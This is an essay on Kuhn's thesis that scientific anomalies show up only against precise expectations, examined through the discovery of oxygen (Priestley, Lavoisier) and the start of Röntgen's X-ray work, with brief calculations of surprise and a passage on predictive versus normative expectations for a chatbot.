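# Do anomalies become visible only against firm shared expectations?

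## Kuhn's claim and the argument for it

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who turned to the history of science and later to its philosophy. His best-known book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes how researchers work for long periods within an agreed framework, which a revolution occasionally replaces with another. In the sixth chapter, Kuhn asked how scientists discover things that nobody was looking for. He argued, against the popular picture of the open-minded observer, that scientists notice something has gone wrong because they have detailed expectations about what should happen.

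Kuhn called an agreed framework a *paradigm*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used the word broadly for everything that a scientific community holds in common, and narrowly for the exemplary pieces of research on which its members model their own, such as Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. The broad sense matters more for the argument about surprise. It includes the theories, model solutions, instruments and procedures that the community takes for granted. *Normal science* is research that extends a paradigm and does not aim at novelty. Kuhn compared it to puzzle-solving, because someone doing a crossword expects familiar methods to work and success to depend mainly on their own skill. Before a field has a paradigm, in what Kuhn called a *pre-paradigm period*, competing schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals.

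Kuhn described an *anomaly* as an occurrence "that does not fit existing ways of ordering phenomena" (quoted in Today in Science History). Not every new finding is an anomaly. Chemists in the later nineteenth century kept finding new elements that filled empty places in the periodic table, and these discoveries conflicted with nothing. A strange reading in an area where nobody has a theory is not an anomaly either. An observation becomes an anomaly when somebody recognises that it conflicts with what they expected.

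Kuhn stated his claim in the book's sixth chapter, "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries". He wrote that novelty ordinarily emerges only for the person who, "knowing with precision what he should expect", can recognise that something has gone wrong. More generally, he wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm", and that the more precise and far-reaching the paradigm is, the more sensitively it indicates anomaly. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions to his claim about novelty, but he did not qualify his claim that anomaly appears only against a paradigm.

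### How Kuhn arrived at it

In 1959 Kuhn spoke at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent, one of many American efforts to promote scientific creativity after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Psychologists there stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to go in different directions. In his paper, "The Essential Tension", Kuhn argued that creative science depends equally on convergent thinking, which means working inside a tradition that one has thoroughly absorbed. He used the title phrase again in "The Response to Crisis", the eighth chapter of the 1962 book, where he wrote that creative scientists must occasionally be able to live in a world out of joint.

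Kuhn's 1959 argument is mostly about people and their training, but two years later, in "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science", he turned to instruments and numbers. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, reconstruct that paper around a laboratory joke he borrowed, a supposed fifth law of thermodynamics which states that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Instruments have limited resolution, and theories idealise. Newton's pendulum, for example, has a weightless thread that does not stretch and a bob with no size, and it swings without air resistance. So when measurements disagree with theory, physicists keep the theory fixed and adjust the apparatus and the corrections, which usually removes the disagreement. Kuhn thinks measurement leads to discovery mainly through the few disagreements that persist, because a serious numerical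 anomaly shows scientists when and where to look for a new kind of thing. The standard example is Neptune, which astronomers found because the observed orbit of Uranus no longer agreed well enough with Newton's theory.

Kuhn thought that the opposite route, from raw measurement to law, rarely worked. He held that scientists must normally know which numerical regularity they are seeking, and design their instruments accordingly, in order to discover it (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) retells his example from chemistry. Before John Dalton's theory of how elements combine, measurements of combining weights were complex and inconsistent. Once chemists had the theory, they could adjust their instruments and techniques with a purpose, and Kuhn remarked that before it the measurements "did not give the same results".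 He approvingly called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The Dalton example also shows how firm expectations can hide anomalies, though. A chemist who adjusts an instrument until it gives the expected numbers gets a better instrument, but also develops a habit of blaming the instrument for unexpected numbers. Kuhn accepted this, writing that the test of an instrument's reliability must inevitably be whether its results compare well with existing theory.

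His third text is a short article in *Science*, "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", from June 1962. Kuhn argued there that to discover something new, a scientist has to recognise both that something exists and what it is, in either order. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, calls these orders "what-that" and "that-what". The Higgs boson is a what-that discovery because physicists described the particle in 1964 and detected it almost fifty years later. In a that-what discovery, scientists find something that nothing had prepared them for and need time to work out what it is. Kuhn thought that historians could date what-that discoveries but that seeking an exact moment for the others was pointless.

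Kuhn's claim about anomaly concerns the that-what kind. Nobody can have a precise expectation of a thing they have never conceived of, but this doesn't contradict his argument, because the precise expectations in it are about everything else in the laboratory. Scientists notice the unknown thing when it violates those expectations.

Schindler points out that Kuhn tacitly required a discoverer to have a correct conception of what was discovered, but never said how correct. The philosopher Robert Hudson argued that a description good enough to pick the thing out will do, even if it is inaccurate. Schindler finds this too lenient, because physicists could pick out cathode rays by the green glow on a glass tube long before J. J. Thomson's work of the 1890s, and nobody credits them with discovering the electron. He would require the discoverer to identify at least some of the thing's essential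 properties. The disagreement affects when a discovery ends more than when it begins, since a person can recognise an anomaly while being quite wrong about its cause.

### The argument in four steps

Kuhn wanted to explain why scientists doing normal science keep running into novelty, even though normal science does not aim at it. His answer in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* has four steps.

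1. A new paradigm accounts well for the observations that are easy to make. To go further, researchers build elaborate special equipment, which they would have no reason to build without a theory of what it will show. Some effects occur only in such equipment.
2. Researchers committed to a paradigm work out its predictions in great detail, and match them to observation with a precision that Kuhn thought they could achieve in no other way. Often the detail has little interest of its own.
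3. Against a precise prediction, a small departure shows. Against a vague one it does not.
4. Researchers resist giving up the paradigm. They are therefore not distracted by every stray result, and the anomalies that do change their minds "penetrate existing knowledge to the core".

The last step is the least intuitive. Karl Popper, the philosopher whom commentators most often contrast with Kuhn, held that a single reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn's scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can. That is a sensible policy if nearly all discrepancies turn out to be errors, and it filters out trivial discrepancies, which disappear under scrutiny, while serious ones remain. But the argument does not rule out a community resisting so strongly that it also discards discrepancies that matter.

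Kuhn offered one piece of evidence for the whole chain: important novelties often emerge from several laboratories at once. This evidence is weaker than he made it sound, because laboratories with a common paradigm have similar equipment as well as common expectations, and the equipment alone could explain why the same effect turns up in several places.

Kuhn also conceded that normal science tends at first to suppress novelties. He illustrated this with an experiment in which people who glimpsed a red six of spades took it for an ordinary card. Part of the suppression comes from what he called *instrumental expectations*. When scientists decide to use a certain apparatus or standard test in a certain way, they also make an assumption about which results can occur.

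The discovery of nuclear fission, which Kuhn treats briefly, shows expectations both delaying and aiding the recognition of an anomaly. In the 1930s researchers who bombarded uranium expected to make elements close to it in weight, so they chose chemical tests aimed mainly at the heavy end of the periodic table. But the uranium was splitting, and one of the products was barium, a far lighter element. The chemists were also adding barium to the solution to precipitate the heavy element they were after, and they could not then separate the added barium from the radioactive product. After almost five years of investigation, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in 1939 that as chemists they ought to rename their supposed radium, actinium and thorium as barium, lanthanum and cerium, but that as "nuclear chemists" close to physics they could not bring themselves to make a leap that contradicted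 all previous experience in the field. The expectation of heavy elements had kept researchers from running the right tests for years, but it also explains why, once the separation failed, the chemists knew they were looking at something extraordinary.

The argument is also most vulnerable here. If expectations sometimes hide anomalies and sometimes reveal them, any historical episode will fit, and the theory explains nothing until someone specifies when to expect each. Kuhn's answer was partly about time (expectations suppress anomalies at first, and awareness comes with longer acquaintance) and partly about precision.

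### What precision does

Suppose that a theory predicts a reading of 100 and the instrument shows 105. How surprising this is depends on how widely readings normally scatter around the prediction. Statisticians measure scatter by the standard deviation, and a simple measure of surprise is the departure divided by that spread:

*surprise = (observed − predicted) / expected spread*

The reading lies 5 standard deviations from the prediction if the expected spread is 1, but only 0.25 if the expected spread is 20. If the scatter follows a normal curve, chance alone produces a departure of 5 standard deviations or more about once in 1.7 million readings, and a departure of 0.25 or more in about four readings out of five. Nobody would have good reason to investigate the second result.

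The spread combines the uncertainty in the prediction with the uncertainty in the instrument. When the two are independent, their squares add. If a theory is accurate to 1 unit and the instrument to 20, the combined spread is √(1² + 20²), or just over 20, and the reading of 105 is still unremarkable. A more precise theory therefore does little to reveal anomalies unless the instrument improves too, which is why Kuhn's argument depends on special equipment as well as precise predictions.

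Researchers can also be wrong about the spread. If they believe it is 1 when it is really 20, four readings in five will seem to be 5 or more standard deviations from the expected value. A sharp expectation without good grounds produces many false anomalies, and the stubbornness of Kuhn's scientists then protects them from being misled.

Something of the kind happened with the speed of light. Bokulich and Bocchi describe the work of Raymond Birge, long the chairman of physics at Berkeley, where Kuhn taught from 1956. In 1929 Birge compared the best available measurements. Albert Michelson, using a rotating mirror, had 299,796 kilometres per second with an error of 4. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey, working indirectly from electrical units, had reported 299,710 with an error of 30. Treat the stated errors as standard deviations, and the two results lie about 2.8 combined standard deviations apart,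 enough to worry a careful physicist. Birge reprocessed the Rosa and Dorsey data and arrived at 299,790 with an error of 10. The gap fell to about 0.6. (A third value, Jean Mercier's 299,700 with an error of 30, was still about 3.2 away from Michelson's.)

In Kuhn's account, an individual scientist does not decide alone how large a mismatch between theory and measurement should be surprising. His 1961 paper includes a small table typical of physics textbooks, with theoretical values of 1.414, 1.732 and 2.236 beside measured values of 1.418, 1.725 and 2.237. The largest mismatch is about 0.4 percent. Whether that counts as agreement depends on the field. Kuhn wrote that in spectroscopy "reasonable agreement" meant a match in the first six or eight digits, a standard all three rows would fail. In the theoretical study of stellar magnitudes, astronomers often accepted a factor of ten. Kuhn admitted,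 and Bloor emphasizes, that the standard is circular, because the only criterion for reasonable agreement is that the numbers appear, with their theory, in a text that the profession accepts. Bloor, who takes a sociological approach, concludes that the standard is a social institution, something like a currency. One can accept the narrower point that individuals do not set the standard alone without accepting all of Bloor's view.

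### Three claims, and four things that can happen to an effect

Kuhn ran together several claims that can be true or false separately.

**Some expectation is necessary.** Read strictly, this is true by definition, since nobody can recognise a conflict with an expectation they do not have. How much expectation is needed, and whether a rough one is enough, remains open. The discovery of the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, suggests that a little theoretical guidance can be enough. By Schindler's account, Carl Anderson discovered it in 1932 without much guidance from theory. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini, by contrast, had Paul Dirac's equation, which predicted antimatter, but apparently lacked the confidence to publish until a year after Anderson. Still, Anderson presumably knew how the tracks of familiar particles should look.

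**Sharper expectations reveal more.** The arithmetic above supports this claim, provided the instrument can register the departure and the researcher has estimated the spread correctly. A case in which a newcomer with loose expectations caught what the experts missed would count against the claim. A sharp expectation is narrow, which is different from a firm one, which is hard to give up. People can hold a vague belief firmly or an exact one provisionally. Sharpness should help people notice a departure, but firmness may keep them from believing what they have noticed.

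**The expectations must be shared across a community.** Kuhn wrote throughout about communities, and his "reasonable agreement" is a professional standard. Still, a lone researcher with a private prediction can be surprised, so sharing may matter less for noticing an anomaly than for persuading colleagues to take it seriously. The community can be small. Kuhn (1962), for example, held that X-rays necessarily violated a paradigm for people who worked on radiation theory or with cathode ray tubes. The community can also be hard to identify. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) raises the difficulty that Kuhn's argument for tradition assumed individuals working within isolated disciplines. Disciplines that study the same object may bring different expectations to it.

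Testing any of these requires distinguishing four things a person may have done or failed to do. *Producing* an effect requires no awareness of it. Kuhn observes that several chemists of the early 1770s must have had oxygen-enriched air in a vessel without knowing it. *Noticing* the effect means registering that something happened. At least one investigator noticed the glow that later led Wilhelm Roentgen to X-rays, but discovered nothing. *Recognising it as an anomaly* means seeing that it conflicts with what one expected. Scientists can come to see a familiar fact as an anomaly only after a new theory has explained it, which the physicist Alan Lightman and the historian Owen Gingerich call "retrorecognition". *Following it up* means devoting time to finding the cause and risking one's reputation on the search.

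The steps of Kuhn's argument apply to different items in this list. Special apparatus helps researchers produce effects, and precise predictions help them notice and recognise those effects. Resistance mainly influences which effects they follow up, and it can encourage or discourage follow-up. A historical case can therefore support one part of his argument and weaken another.

### Two meanings of "should"

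Kuhn describes a scientist who knows what he "should expect", and says that Roentgen's screen glowed when it should not have. In physics, "should" causes no confusion because it refers to a *predictive expectation*, a belief about what a system will do. With things that people make, "should" often expresses a *normative expectation* instead, a standard for what the system ought to do, whether or not anyone predicts that it will.

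Developers of a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, usually hold both kinds of expectation at once. A team might think its chatbot ought to correct every factual mistake a user makes, but predict that it will correct 90 percent of them. If tests show 90 percent, the chatbot falls short of the standard, but nobody is surprised. If they show 60 percent, it misses both the standard and the prediction. If they show 100 percent, it meets the standard, but the team still has to explain why its prediction was wrong.

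"What the model should do" can therefore mean a prediction or a standard, and only the prediction directly fits Kuhn's argument about precision. A prediction comes with an expected spread, so we can measure the size of a departure from it. Under the standard in the example, every uncorrected mistake counts as a fault, but the standard doesn't show how unusual the fault is or whether it was rarer last month. A standard does, however, let someone object to behaviour that nobody had made a prediction about.

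## Oxygen, 1772 to 1777

Oxygen is the first discovery that Kuhn examines in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. In the early 1770s nearly all chemists explained burning by the phlogiston theory, which Johann Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl had developed around the beginning of the century. They thought that combustible things contain a subtle substance called phlogiston and release it into the air as they burn. According to the notes to *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic chemistry papers, the theory explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. Air could hold only so much phlogiston, and the flame died when the air was full. Chemists thought that animals also released phlogiston when they breathed.

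The theory also covered metals. Most metals turn to powder when heated long enough in the open air. Chemists called the powder a *calx* and the process *calcination*, and they believed that the metal had lost its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston, restored the metal. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist who defended the theory all his life, described each metal as a compound of phlogiston and its own calx. According to modern chemistry, a burning body takes oxygen from the air instead of losing phlogiston, and a calx is usually a metal combined with oxygen.

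### Why weight became a problem

Chemists had reported since the sixteenth century that lead gets heavier when it turns to calx, although it ought to get lighter if a metal loses something in the change. Kuhn gives two reasons why this troubled so few of them. They did not always treat weight as the measure of how much matter a body contains, so a reaction that changed a body's colour and volume might also change its weight. Also, most natural bodies, such as wood, lose weight in a fire. As eighteenth-century chemists used the balance more often and learned to collect the gases from their reactions, they found more cases of weight gain. They also gradually absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation and came to insist that a gain in weight must be a gain in matter, which meant that a heavier calx had to contain something the metal did not.

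The historian Henry Guerlac complicates this account in *Lavoisier—The Crucial Year* (1961). He points out that chemists had used the conservation of matter as a working principle since the early seventeenth century, but until about 1772 they still disagreed about whether metals in general gain weight when calcined. The influential Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave had weighed an iron bar hot and cold, found no difference, and suspected that impurities caused the gain in calcined metals. In 1753 Rudolph Vogel of Göttingen reported that only lead gained weight, while tin and copper stayed the same and zinc and antimony became slightly lighter.

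Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a lawyer and amateur chemist in Dijon, settled the question of whether metals gain weight when heated in air. He heated copper, iron, steel, tin, antimony, bismuth and zinc for one to five hours, stirring them so that air reached every part. Each metal gained a characteristic amount of weight. On 8 February 1772 the chemist Pierre Macquer read a long report on this work to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Antoine Lavoisier, then twenty-eight and a junior member, attended.

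A quarrel in Dijon, Guyton's home town, had already shown how awkward the result would be. In 1764 a physician there named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and lifts the metal, so the metal gets heavier when the phlogiston leaves. A pseudonymous critic ridiculed the idea that a body can gain weight by losing something, and wrote that every physicist who believed in universal gravitation should oppose Chardenon. Guyton tried to reconcile the two sides by supposing that phlogiston is merely lighter than air, so that it buoys a metal up as a balloon would. According to Guerlac, Guyton's contemporaries soon exposed the fallacy.

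Weight gain became an anomaly when chemists had both a firm expectation about weight and reliable measurements that conflicted with it. This agrees with Kuhn's argument that anomalies need a background of expectation. But the expectation came largely from physics, while the anomaly created problems for the phlogiston theory.

Lavoisier had shown no interest in combustion before 1772. In a memorandum of 8 August he considered whether air might combine with metals. By 10 September he had bought an ounce of phosphorus to find out whether it absorbs air as it burns, and by late October he knew that both phosphorus and sulphur do. On 2 November he deposited a sealed note with the Academy's secretary, which let him establish priority without publishing. In it he wrote that both substances gain weight because a "prodigious quantity of air" combines with their vapours, and that metals probably gain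 weight for the same reason. He had already turned lead oxide back into lead in a closed vessel and found that it gave off a considerable quantity of air.

Guerlac thinks that Guyton's experiments helped to start Lavoisier on this work. His evidence includes a note in which Lavoisier wrote that Guyton had completely demonstrated the gain in weight. The note has no date, and Guerlac guesses that Lavoisier wrote it in the summer or early autumn of 1772. Whatever prompted him, Lavoisier was thinking about air as an ingredient of burnt substances two years before he handled oxygen, the gas that would explain the gain in weight.

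### A gas that burned too well

Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first claimant to prepare fairly pure oxygen. Kuhn writes that he did so through an elaborate chain of experiments designed to remove phlogiston from heat, so even a mistaken theory could lead a chemist to the gas. Kuhn leaves Scheele out of the rest of the story because others had repeatedly announced the discovery before Scheele published, although he acknowledges in a footnote that one historian rated Scheele's role differently.

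In *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air* (1775), Priestley recounted using a new burning lens, twelve inches across, to heat a great variety of substances and see what "airs", or gases, they would yield. On 1 August 1774 he heated mercuric oxide, a red powder that forms when mercury is heated in air. A candle burned in the resulting gas with a remarkably vigorous flame. The only gas he knew that behaved like this was nitrous oxide, which he made from materials derived from nitric acid. But nobody had used nitric acid to make the red powder, and he was "utterly at a loss how to account for it".

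He suspected his materials first. The apothecary might have sold him a similar red powder that chemists made with nitric acid. He obtained a second sample from a friend who guaranteed it, and a third in Paris that October, where he also told Lavoisier about the gas. (The two powders are actually the same compound, as neither man knew.)

Priestley continued to assume that the gas was nitrous oxide until 19 November. Shaking nitrous oxide in water for a few moments would normally stop it from supporting a flame. He shook the new gas more than ten times as much, and a candle still burned strongly in it. After further trials he was sure that the two gases were different, but it did not occur to him that anyone could breathe the new one.

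Priestley concluded from this that discoveries owe more to chance than to any "pre-conceived theory", which runs against Kuhn's view. The notes in *Elements and Atoms* partly support him, describing him as studying new gases with little idea of what their properties would be. That is fair for the new gases, but he had detailed expectations about the familiar ones, and he could be surprised in November because he knew how much shaking nitrous oxide could withstand.

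### The test for the goodness of air

Priestley had published a way to measure how good air was for breathing. When he mixed nitric oxide, which he called "nitrous air", with common air over water, red fumes appeared, the water absorbed them, and the mixture shrank. The better the air was for breathing, the more it shrank. Chemists soon adopted the test, according to *Air and Water*, a history of the chemistry of the period, so by 1775 it was a shared instrument. They explained it by phlogiston. According to the historian Pere Grapí, they reasoned that nitric oxide carries an excess of phlogiston, which passes to the air, and that air already containing a lot of phlogiston is less good.

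In modern terms, nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves:

*2 NO + O₂ → 2 NO₂*

Two volumes of nitric oxide therefore remove one volume of oxygen, and three volumes of gas disappear altogether. Priestley's standard procedure was to add one volume of nitric oxide to two volumes of the gas he was testing. For two volumes of gas and *n* volumes of nitric oxide,

*residue = 2 + n − 3 × (oxygen removed)*

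where the oxygen removed is either all the oxygen present or *n*/2, whichever is smaller.

Two volumes of common air contain about 0.42 volumes of oxygen. One volume of nitric oxide is more than enough to remove it all, leaving a residue of 3 − 1.26, or about 1.74 volumes. With two volumes of pure oxygen, the nitric oxide runs out after removing only half a volume of oxygen, leaving 1.5 volumes. The two residues differ by about a quarter of a volume, even though one gas contains almost five times as much oxygen as the other.

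The arithmetic also shows why the test was poor at detecting anything better than common air. One volume of nitric oxide cannot remove more than half a volume of oxygen, so a gas that is 25 percent oxygen leaves the same residue as pure oxygen. Common air is about 21 percent oxygen, so the test's scale ended just above it. The test could rank bad air very well, from a residue of 3 volumes for air with no oxygen down to 1.74 for common air. *Elements and Atoms* notes that Priestley had developed it when he thought that no gas was fitter to breathe than common air.

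### Ten days in March 1775

Priestley did not try the test on his new gas until 1 March 1775, because he hardly suspected it was wholesome. The gas shrank about as much as common air, so he concluded that it was common air. He later realised that the fumes had been a deeper red and the shrinkage slightly greater than with common air, but at the time he was "fully possessed by the notion of there being no air better than common air".

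The phlogiston theory allowed for an air better than common air. Priestley remarked that he might naturally have imagined one containing less phlogiston than the atmosphere, but he had no idea that it was possible. Kuhn even claims that phlogiston chemists would not have found such a gas entirely unexpected, which is hard to reconcile with how often Priestley said he was astonished. Priestley went wrong because he held the more ordinary belief that common air was as good as air could be.

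The next day Priestley put a lighted candle into the mixture left over from the test. If the gas had been common air, the nitric oxide would have spoiled it and the candle would have gone out. Instead the candle burned better than in common air. Priestley could not remember why he had tried this, and thought he probably would not have if there had been no lighted candle in front of him. He still told his friends that the gas was common air.

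On 8 March Priestley put a mouse into two ounce-measures of the gas. A full-grown mouse would have lived about a quarter of an hour in that much common air, but this one lasted half an hour and revived when he held it to the fire. The result made him suspect that the gas was better than common air, but one mouse did not convince him, because he knew survival times varied enough that another might have lasted half an hour in common air.

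On 9 March Priestley applied the nitric oxide test to the air that the mouse had breathed. Common air would by then have been too foul to react with nitric oxide, so two measures of it mixed with one of nitric oxide would have kept a volume close to three. Instead, the mixture shrank to about 1.56 measures, two ninths less than the original two measures of air. He had never known common air to lose more than a fifth, whatever the proportions. The next morning he added a second measure of nitric oxide, and to his "utter astonishment" the mixture shrank to almost half its original volume.

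He then measured a fresh sample, adding nitric oxide step by step. This table compares his results with the simplified arithmetic, starting from two volumes of gas in each case.

| Nitric oxide added | Residue, common air (calculated) | Residue, pure oxygen (calculated) | Residue, Priestley's gas (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.5 | less than with common air |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
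| 3 | 3.74 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 0 | a little over 1 |
| 5 | 5.74 | 1.0 | about 2 |

Priestley's gas did not shrink as far as pure oxygen should, probably because it was impure and because the reaction over water does not exactly follow the 2-to-1 ratio. But the difference from common air is unmistakable from the second volume onwards. He estimated that it was between four and five times as good as common air, close to the modern figure.

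Kuhn uses this episode as his example of an instrumental expectation, an assumption built into a standard test, but some of his details are wrong. He writes that two volumes of common air and one of nitric oxide leave one volume. This is impossible if the air is ordinary, because the nitrogen alone takes up nearly 1.6 volumes and does not react. Priestley's limit of one fifth also means that at least 1.6 volumes must remain. *Elements and Atoms*, which cites James Conant's case history of the phlogiston theory, the same work that Kuhn cites, gives 1.8. (The calculation there rounds the oxygen in air to 20 percent.)

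Kuhn may have confused two versions of the test. The article *Eudiometer* in the 1797 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes Priestley's original instrument as using equal quantities of the two gases. With one measure of each, a chemist who shook the tube quickly could get a residue of about one measure.

Kuhn also says that four times the usual amount of nitric oxide left almost no residue. That is right for pure oxygen, but Priestley's sample of March 1775 left about half its original volume. The best sample he reports in the same account, a gas from red lead, left a third.

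On 9 March Priestley learned from the standard test, in the standard proportion, that the gas was better than common air. He tried a second measure of nitric oxide only after that, nine days after the first test. Kuhn instead has him giving up the standard procedure "only much later", and then seeing what he had. On 1 March Priestley was comparing the gas with fresh common air, and the difference was too small to catch his attention. On 9 March he expected hardly any shrinkage, so the result of the same test greatly surprised him. Kuhn is right that the procedure encouraged the mistake, but Priestley could correct it without abandoning the procedure, once he had a sharper prediction to compare the result with.

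### What Lavoisier expected

Lavoisier began his own experiments on mercuric oxide in November 1774, a month after he met Priestley, and reported them to the Academy in the spring of 1775. According to *Elements and Atoms*, he mentioned neither Priestley's work nor their conversation. He had used the same nitric oxide test and made the same mistake, describing the gas as "air itself entire without alteration", except that it was purer and more respirable. He made this mistake despite his doubts about phlogiston, because the test gave nearly the same reading for the new gas and common air whatever the chemist believed about combustion.

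By 1777, probably with a second hint from Priestley, Lavoisier had decided that the gas was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. That year he also read a paper that, according to the translator of his fuller 1783 critique, was his first public attack on the phlogiston theory. He now argued that burning bodies and calcined metals gain weight because they take up this gas. Priestley never agreed. He had concluded in 1775 that common air consists of nitric acid and earth with some phlogiston, and that the new gas was air with less phlogiston than usual.

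Kuhn thinks that Lavoisier could see a new substance partly because he already knew that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory. The gas was "a thing he was already prepared to discover". In Kuhn's view, Priestley could not see it because he would have had to give up the theory. This reasonably explains why they disagreed about what the gas was, but it does not show that Lavoisier was better at recognising anomalies. While still believing in phlogiston, Priestley noticed that the candle burned too strongly, worked out which of his expectations the gas violated, and kept testing it for seven months.

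Lavoisier doubted one theory but very firmly expected the weights before and after a reaction to balance. Guerlac argues that the key to his method was using the balance systematically for gases as well as for liquids and solids. Someone who tracks weights in this way, and finds that burnt sulphur has gained weight, will look for whatever the air has lost. Lavoisier therefore had a partial description of the substance before he identified it, which brought him closer than Priestley to what Schindler calls a what-that discovery.

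Kuhn's claim that precise paradigms reveal anomalies faces a further difficulty, because he also writes that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists studying gases. Priestley could not have derived exact predictions from a theory in that state. His precise expectations came from laboratory experience of, for example, how long a mouse lives in a known quantity of air, or how far common air shrinks with nitric oxide. The oxygen case is therefore better evidence that sharp expectations help people notice anomalies than that those expectations must come from a firm general theory.

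### Who discovered oxygen?

Kuhn refused to name a discoverer of oxygen. Priestley's sample was impure, and if collecting impure oxygen counted as discovering it, so would bottling ordinary air. Priestley also misidentified the gas, in 1774 as nitrous oxide and in 1775 as air with less phlogiston than usual. But Lavoisier was wrong about it too, because he believed to the end of his life that oxygen gas forms when a "principle of acidity" combines with caloric, a supposed substance of heat. Chemists kept the acidity principle until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, so requiring a correct theory would date the discovery too late. Kuhn would say only that it happened between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards.

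Hudson, whose 2001 paper Schindler summarises, disagreed and credited Priestley with the discovery. He requires a description good enough to identify the thing and a *material demonstration* that something fits it. According to Hudson, Priestley described a highly respirable gas that supports combustion and is a constituent of common air. Priestley demonstrated it by showing that the gas was not carbon dioxide, which puts out flames and kills animals, and that it did better than common air in the nitric oxide test. Lavoisier's 1775 description of the gas as good common air would not have distinguished it from the atmosphere, and his tests were less thorough.

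Hudson's description calls the new gas a constituent of common air, which does not fit Priestley's own account. Priestley thought that removing phlogiston from common air would produce the gas, not that common air already contained it as an ingredient. *Elements and Atoms* comments that he had argued plausibly that the gas was a component of the atmosphere but had not decisively shown it. Without the phrase about a constituent, Hudson's description would still pick out oxygen.

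Schindler also wants a discoverer to identify some of the thing's essential properties, and he divides the credit for oxygen. He grants that Priestley discovered *that* it exists, and says that Lavoisier discovered *what* it is, a gas with its own mass that reacts with other substances in combustion. On his view, a discovery needs both parts.

But Schindler's requirement may not exclude Priestley. Schindler allows what was known at the time to determine which properties are enough to single something out, and in March 1775 Priestley knew of no other gas that sustained both a flame and a mouse so much better than common air. To deny Priestley the whole discovery, Schindler has to hold that these properties are not essential to oxygen, while its role in combustion is.

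## X-rays, 1895

Kuhn's second example, the discovery of X-rays, began with an accident and contributed to no obvious upheaval in theory for at least a decade. Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, who discovered them, was a professor of physics at Würzburg. He was fifty and an experienced experimenter, but according to Glasser's biography, *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays* (1931), he had only begun studying cathode rays that autumn. Cathode rays are streams of electrons that leave the negative electrode when an experimenter pumps most of the air out of a glass tube and applies a high voltage. They make the glass glow where they hit it. In 1895 physicists still disagreed about what the rays were.

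### The screen that should have stayed dark

In *On a New Kind of Rays*, his paper of December 1895, Röntgen describes sending the discharge of a large induction coil through a tube wrapped closely in black paper or thin card, in a completely darkened room. A nearby sheet of paper, painted on one side with the fluorescent salt barium platinocyanide, lit up when the tube discharged, whichever side faced the tube. The International Union of Crystallography says the sheet was two metres away when he first noticed the glow, but Röntgen's paper gives two metres only as a distance at which he could still see it.

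Two things might have made the screen shine, and neither should have reached it. The first was light, but the card blocked sunlight, ultraviolet light and the light of an electric arc. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), Röntgen was convinced that his cover was light-tight.

The other was the cathode rays themselves. Philipp Lenard, a German physicist, had brought them out of the tube into open air and measured how quickly the air absorbed them. Röntgen quotes his figures, which run from 3.10 to 4.10 per centimetre, depending on how well the experimenter had evacuated the tube. With an absorption coefficient *k* and a distance *x* in centimetres,

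*fraction remaining = e^(−kx)*

Between 2 and 5 percent of cathode rays remain after one centimetre of air. After five centimetres, less than one part in five million remains, even at the lowest absorption coefficient, so a screen a hand's breadth away, let alone across the room, should have shown nothing.

This expectation was as precise as Kuhn's account requires, although half of it was everyday knowledge that black card stops light. It also depended on the assumption that the tube gave off only light and cathode rays, which Röntgen had no reason to question until he had checked the cover and the range.

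It is uncertain how much of this Röntgen was thinking at the time. He cited Lenard's figures in December, after weeks of work, and Glasser had to piece together the first evening from other people's reports. The date of 8 November comes from an address that the English physicist Silvanus Thompson gave in 1897. A letter from Röntgen's wife Bertha confirms the month. She wrote in March 1896 that he had first told her about the rays in November. Glasser adds that Röntgen's two assistants heard nothing until late December.

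### Seven weeks of tests

In a lecture at Würzburg on 23 January 1896, Röntgen said he had found "by accident" that the rays went through black paper. He then tried wood, paper and books, but still believed he was "the victim of deception" until he recorded the effect on photographic plates. Latson (2015), drawing on an article in *Physics Today*, lists the first obstacles Röntgen put in front of the screen: a sheet of black cardboard, then another, then a book of 1,000 pages, then a wooden shelf board more than 2.5 centimetres thick.

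Röntgen must have held his expectations firmly to distrust his own eyes this much. But he could also use those expectations to decide what to check, since the glow meant that at least one of them was false. The table arranges his main tests by the explanation each one addressed, which is not necessarily the order in which he performed them.

| Possible explanation | What Röntgen did | What he found |
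|---|---|---|
| Light leaked through the cover | Placed thick, opaque objects in front of the screen | The screen glowed behind the book, and pine boards 2 to 3 cm thick absorbed very little |
| Another part of the electrical circuit caused the glow | Traced the source and took a pinhole photograph of the covered tube | The rays came from the tube |
| His eyes misled him | Replaced the screen with photographic plates | The plates confirmed many of his observations |
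| Cathode rays travelled further than expected | Compared the glow at 10 and 20 cm, and applied strong magnets | The glow weakened roughly with the square of the distance, and no magnet bent the rays |
| The tube gave off ultraviolet light | Tried prisms, lenses and fine powders | He found no clear refraction and no regular reflection |

The comparison of distances was especially strong evidence that Röntgen's rays were not Lenard's. Radiation that spreads evenly from a small source is a quarter as strong at twice the distance, and Röntgen found nearly that. The extra ten centimetres of air would have weakened Lenard's rays by a further factor of about 29 trillion.

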